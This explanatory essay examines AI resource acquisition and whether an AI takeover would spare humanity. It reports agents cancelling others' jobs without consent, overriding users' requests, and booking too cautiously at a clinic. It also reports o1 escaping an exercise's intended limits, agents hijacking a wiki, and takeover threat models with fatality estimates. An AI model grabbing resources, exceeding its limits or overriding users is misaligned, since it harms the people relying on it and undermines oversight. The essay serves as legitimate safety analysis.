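In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) used four simulated settings to test how five leading models behave as agents when there isn't enough for everyone. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent to run their jobs overnight, and all the agents drew on one budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. In one version of this setting, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. Any agent could cancel or shrink another's jobs.

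OpenAI's GPT models and the Chinese model Qwen3.8-max acquired resources without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times per run, and Claude Opus 5 never did. The comparison needs some caution because the work was part of an Anthropic research program, a Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgments against people's.

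Teams did badly more often because agents did nothing than because they took from others. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for one GPT model and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. Runs with unauthorized cancellations usually completed more valuable work than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because the agents canceled less important jobs.

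In the other settings, agents shared machines for testing software before a release, appointments at a full clinic, and group orders or bookings. Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. The table shows the two Claude models' results in three settings, as percentages of the best possible score.

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) | One agent per user (Opus 5, Sonnet 5) |
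|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Testing machines | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic appointments | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

At the clinic, the Claude agents often took too little. An urgent patient could get a same-day appointment only if the agent moved a routine one. Opus 5's agents often booked a later day instead, and Sonnet 5's often offered a waitlist or self-care advice. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the success rate from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. With these instructions, both teams did better than a single agent without them.

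Instructions worked less well for group orders and bookings. In each scenario, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against the request. Rules against overriding others reduced overrides among the Claude teams but didn't end them. Some overrides happened because agents placed orders before reading their messages. When the experimenters reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages, 73% of Opus 5's runs honored the request, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without the block.

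These results show that how much agents take from others varies a lot between models, and that a rule built into the system can work where a written one fails. They don't show how much an agent would accumulate if it could, because each agent had a limited set of tasks and the simulation ended with the night or morning. An agent that cancels a rival's job to finish its own is competing for what its task needs, while Bostrom's agents would keep acquiring resources beyond that.

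Real incidents show that agents sometimes take access nobody gave them. Paliskara and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which a group of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki, and another that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They note that such behavior arose even though the agents shared the goal of solving a security task. Estimating how often this happens would require knowing how many similar agents stayed within bounds.

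### Whether moderate agents would last

Even if most agents take only what they need, the few that take more might come to control most resources. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this possibility in a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?". He started from Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, under which agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage because they can gather resources as their rivals do and differ only in how they finally use them.

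Carlsmith thinks the assumption may fail against what he calls "locust-like" values, which favor consuming resources and expanding as fast as possible. An agent that wants to make paperclips has a reason to save some of a galaxy's resources for paperclips. A locust would burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Two agents that want to use resources could agree not to waste them in a race, but a locust has no reason to join that agreement, since it doesn't regard the burning as waste.

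A small advantage could matter over a long time. If locusts began with 0.1% of all resources and their holdings grew 1% a year relative to everyone else's, they would hold half of everything after about 700 years. Other traits could have a similar effect, such as a willingness to lie or a lack of interest in whether one's goals are good. Agents might also come to value growth for its own sake because those that do so tend to win.

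The calculation assumes that moderate agents can't protect their share or stop the locusts from growing. One commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defense would be easier than attack in space, and guessed that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is less confident about defense. He thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, but warns that this control could become totalitarian or stop people from learning and experimenting.

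For now, developers and customers select AI systems and can reject one that takes too much, but only if they notice. In the shared-budget experiment, a developer who picked agents only by the value of the work they completed might have favored the ones that canceled other people's jobs.

### Evidence that could change minds

Gallow asks for careful empirical work on what future AI systems are likely to want. One useful test would be to give agents a task that needs 100 units of computing power, let them take up to 10,000 without asking, and repeat the test as models improve. If stronger models still took only about 100 units, even on long tasks with no sign that anyone was watching, people who expect agents to take all they can would have reason to doubt that view. If the amount rose with capability and clear instructions did little to reduce it, Thorstad would have reason to doubt that AI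 systems hold back from taking resources within their reach.

No test could offer a prize as large as control of the world, so good behavior in tests wouldn't fully address Theorem 3. To do that, designers would need to show that an agent would keep to its limits however much it could gain by breaking them. Carlsmith's worry depends instead on whether moderate agents could defend what they have and detect a locust while it was still small.

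## Whether abundance would leave room for people

An agent that can always use more resources might still leave people alone if what they need is a tiny part of what it has. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of that. An AI system that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave Earth its sunlight and lose almost nothing. Like Tipler's claim about abundance, this argument doesn't require the AI to value people, because it relies only on how little the AI would lose by sparing them.

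Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that having to give up only a little sunlight isn't a reason for a superintelligence to spare Earth. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, the same fraction as $77 of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault doesn't send people $77 merely because he wouldn't miss it.

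Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, about 0.06% of his fortune and more than a million times the share that Earth needs. One added that sending everyone $77 would bankrupt him, whereas an AI would have to spare only one Earth. Another answered that Arnault picks his own causes, and that humanity would be one of countless things an AI could give a little to.

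Yudkowsky wrote that he meant the comparison narrowly. Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but his wealth doesn't make him want it. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want people to live, it wouldn't need a large Solar System. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people run on 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### What it would take to keep the sunlight

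The $77 covers only the light that lands on Earth, and keeping Earth lit might mean giving up much more of a collector swarm's light. In a design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, machines take Mercury apart to build mirrors all around the Sun, at about Mercury's present distance. Unless the builders left a gap, the finished swarm would put Earth in the dark.

If the Sun were a point, its light would reach Earth in a narrow cone. Mercury's orbit is 39% of the way from the Sun to Earth, so the cone's radius there would be 39% of Earth's, or about 2,470 kilometers. A circular gap of radius ρ takes up (ρ/2r)² of the surface of a sphere of radius r. For r = 57.9 million kilometers, that fraction is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which matches Yudkowsky's figure.

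But the Sun's radius is 109 times Earth's. To keep full daylight, Earth needs light from the whole disc, and that light travels in a bundle that narrows from the Sun's width to Earth's. At Mercury's distance, the bundle's radius is

0.613 × 696,000 km + 0.387 × 6,370 km ≈ 429,000 km.

The gap is then about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, some 30,000 times larger than before.

Earth also moves, so either the collectors steer out of the way as the gap follows Earth around its orbit, or the builders leave a permanently empty band around the sphere. The band takes up a fraction ρ/r of the sphere. The table gives each share and what the same share of Arnault's fortune would be.

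| | Sun treated as a point | Sun treated as a disc |
|---|---|---|
| Collectors steer out of the way | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ($77) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ ($2.3 million) |
| Permanently empty band | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ ($7.2 million) | 0.74% ($1.3 billion) |

An AI could avoid most of this loss. Nearly all the light that passes through the band misses Earth, and a second ring of collectors farther out could catch it. If the ring were 10% farther from the Sun than Earth is, it would need about 12% as much collecting area as the whole swarm.

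Closing the gap and lighting Earth artificially would probably take less of the Sun's output than leaving the gap open. Suppose the swarm turns a third of the sunlight into power and lamps turn half of that power into light. Replacing Earth's sunlight would then take about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output, or $460 on Arnault's scale. Mirrors that redirected sunlight toward Earth might lose even less.

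With these corrections, sparing Earth would still take few of the AI's resources, but an indifferent AI would be unlikely to spare it by accident. Someone would have to keep steering the collectors or running the lamps for as long as people lived there. The swarm would also give off waste heat as infrared radiation, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that Earth could receive about as much energy from it as from the Sun. Doubling the heat that Earth absorbs would raise its average temperature from 288 kelvin (about 15°C) to about 342 kelvin (nearly 70°C). The AI would have to aim the heat elsewhere or shield the planet.

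It might also want the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* argues that most of the Sun's usable energy is in its mass, and predicts that advanced AI will turn at least half of that mass into computers and other machines within 10,000 years. Competing AI systems would have an especially strong incentive to do this quickly. Even then, lighting Earth would take very little of the Sun's mass. The sunlight that reaches Earth each second carries as much energy as about 2 kilograms of matter. If fusion releases 0.7% of the energy in its fuel, lighting Earth for 5 billion years would use about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's mass.

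### What comparative advantage guarantees

People might not have to rely on an AI's generosity if they could pay for their sunlight. Economists have known for two centuries that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at producing everything, a principle called comparative advantage.

Yudkowsky illustrates comparative advantage with two countries. In Freedonia, 10 hotdogs take 6 hours of work and 15 buns take 4. In Sylvania, either batch takes 10 hours. If each country makes 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, both still end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

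Trade helps because Sylvania gives up fewer buns than Freedonia to make a hotdog, even though it makes hotdogs more slowly. In the time each country takes to make 10 hotdogs, Freedonia could make 22.5 buns and Sylvania only 15.

The example assumes that Sylvania keeps its land. Suppose Freedonia could save 5 hours by seizing that land and applying its own better methods there. Trade saves Freedonia only 1 hour, so conquest would save more time than trade if the fighting took less than 4 hours.

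*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* traces this to the model's assumption that each party can refuse to trade. In the version by the economist David Ricardo, England and Portugal can each live on what they make, so neither accepts a deal that leaves it worse off. A conqueror who could command everyone's labor would still assign the work efficiently, but the people doing it might get nothing. On this account, the principle never applied to horses, because they couldn't refuse their owners.

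Even a peaceful market might not leave people enough to live on. According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, the principle of comparative advantage shows who should do which task to produce the most, but not what anyone will earn. The economist Noah Smith has used the principle to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs, but *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* reports that he makes an exception when people and AI compete for a scarce resource such as energy.

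A rough calculation illustrates that competition. If crops turn 1% of sunlight into food, feeding a person who uses 100 watts takes 10,000 watts of sunlight, the day-and-night average for roughly 55 square meters of land. Solar panels on the same land would supply about 2,000 watts. If a machine could do the person's job on 200 watts, the land could run ten machines. The person would have to produce more than all ten combined to be worth feeding, unless they owned the land and could keep it.

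### Whether other AI systems would protect people's property

Barnett thinks people probably could keep it. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, he argues that an AI planning to kill people for their resources would have to consider more than the effort of killing them. People would resist, laws might stand in the way, and other AI systems might stop trusting an agent that preyed on the weak. He notes that the United States could easily occupy Costa Rica but has little to gain by doing so.

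Others replied that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anyone had a chance to fight back. Barnett doubted that the AI's losses would be zero, and pointed out that they need only exceed its gains for an attack to be a bad choice.

Sparing people would take few resources, which helps his case. If killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth, any risk above one in a billion of losing everything would make the attack a bad bet. But sparing people carries risks too. Yudkowsky and Soares point out, on the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people could build a rival superintelligence. If the AI thought leaving people free was riskier than attacking them, it would have a reason to attack that had nothing to do with their land or sunlight. It might instead watch them closely, which would probably take few resources.

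AI systems could also enforce property rights among themselves without extending them to people. Another commenter on the essay asked how a society could respect the property rights of dogs. A dog can't read a contract, so a person could cheat it out of everything without breaking any rules. People dealing with far more capable agents might lose their land through trades they didn't understand. To prevent this, other AI systems would have to care whether a deal was fair to the people who signed it.

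### Preferences that a little would satisfy

Property rights would matter less if AI systems didn't want much. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers satisfy an AI's modest preferences as long as it behaves safely.

Suppose an AI considers the promised reward as good as a 99% chance of getting what it wants most, and is 95% sure that the developers will keep their promise. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, attempting one is the better choice only if the chance of success is above 94%. The reward could therefore keep a moderately capable system cooperative, but a superintelligence might well be more than 94% sure of winning. According to the proposal, AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity would still be likely to take control.

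Developers also have a reason not to build easily satisfied AI systems. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines OpenAI building an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. The company would call it a failure and build another. He also argues that an AI content with modest results might build a successor that is not content with them, since the successor would achieve those results too.

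He cites a 2024 security exercise as evidence that training already favors persistence. OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model found it could reach the system running the exercise, started a new copy of the program and had it print the text. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces systems that look for ways around obstacles, but weaker evidence that they will want all the sunlight, because o1 went beyond the intended limits to finish its task and then had no further use for the access.

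### How little concern would be enough

Even if an AI kept expanding, people could survive if it cared about them slightly. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would delay the expansion of an AI's industry by less than a month, and would probably use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. That is in line with Christiano's guess in his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*.

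The delay matters because the universe is expanding. By one common estimate, about one five-billionth of the galaxies a civilization could reach become unreachable each year. A month's delay would therefore lose about one 60-billionth of them.

How much concern this requires depends on what else the AI wants. Suppose its utility is the logarithm of its resources, plus a bonus w if people survive. Giving up a small fraction f of its resources lowers the logarithm by about f, so even a very slight concern for people, any w greater than one 60-billionth, would lead it to spare them.

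Now suppose the AI's utility is linear in resources, so the last star is worth as much to it as the first. If 4 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each are within reach, one part in 60 billion is almost 7 billion stars. The AI spares people only if it values their survival more than everything it could do with those stars. An AI might prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, yet value them far less than that. "Slight concern" protects people only if it means the AI is willing to give up a small share of all its resources, however large the total is.

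Redwood Research thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to spare people, either because of its training or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, might reward it for doing so. The estimate falls to about 70% after allowing for ways a small motivation might not be enough. One reader found the reasoning sensible but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%. Nobody has observed a takeover, so these numbers mainly show how much informed people disagree.

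Even the more hopeful estimate, from Redwood Research, is that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Some of those deaths would come from the takeover itself, when killing people might help an AI win. Even if an AI would lose little by leaving sunlight for people, that would not prevent these deaths.

### The early period

The estimate of one part in 60 billion also assumes a patient AI with no rivals. An AI that discounts the future by 5% a year loses about 0.4% of the value of its plans by waiting a month, roughly 250 million times that estimate.

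Competition could make an AI give up even more to protect people. Suppose two AI systems have equal industries that double every month, and one stops growing for a month to protect people. It ends up half the size of the other, and its share of the total falls from a half to a third. If those shares carry over to all future resources, the AI has given up a sixth of them. Having several AI systems might therefore harm people if the systems raced, though it might help if they enforced property rights. Redwood Research lists impatience and an uncontrolled industrial race among the main reasons that an AI's slight concern for people might not save them.

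Earth matters most at this stage because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, even an AI with limited wants would start there. Waste heat alone could do a lot of damage. If industry on Earth grew to about 67 times humanity's present energy use, its heat would warm the planet by 0.7 K. AI-run industry that started at humanity's present level and doubled every year would reach that point in about six years.

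An AI that wanted to protect Earth could move its industry into space before then. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules. Even if launches used ten times that much, sending up a million tonnes of machinery would take only about as much energy as humanity uses in ten hours. If that were enough to start mines and factories on Mercury, most of the expansion could happen there. In Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, machines take 31 years to dismantle Mercury, and Earth loses most of its sunlight only in the last two or three years.

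That suggests a patient AI that cares about Earth could spare it in the early period without giving up much. But an AI in a hurry could use Earth and Mercury at the same time. If it destroyed the living world, sparing people would become harder, because it would have to manufacture things that Earth now supplies. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made this point with the example of an AI that would pay one dollar for a person's survival. A dollar might be enough while air and food are plentiful, but it wouldn't pay for a place in an artificial habitat.

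### What an AI would be trying to preserve

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an AI cared slightly about humans, its concern would probably take a form that people wouldn't want. The AI could have all of humanity's values at a low weight, and people might then get a small but pleasant corner of the universe. But it could instead have a distorted version of a few of those values, and even a large share of resources might not help people in that case.

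They compare this to how people care about nature. Someone who wants to preserve a forest might still remove parasites that eat other animals alive, if that were easy. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise change whatever it disliked about people. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including the first wish for everyone to die. It might also hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them.

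Yudkowsky and Soares offer these outcomes as illustrations, not predictions, and the list doesn't show how likely any of them is. An AI trained on human writing would have seen people object to nearly all of them, so it would at least know what people want. Whether it would act on that knowledge depends on whether it cares about people's own wishes or about some picture of humanity it finds appealing.

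The resources required also affect how an AI would act on its concern for people. Redwood Research estimates that scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth of an AI's resources. Keeping their bodies alive would take more, and preserving Earth would take more still, though probably less than a billionth. An AI with barely enough concern to act might therefore choose the option that uses the least, moving people into shelters or onto computers while it boiled the oceans. Its specified values would then cover people's survival but still omit the forests, the oceans and most other species.
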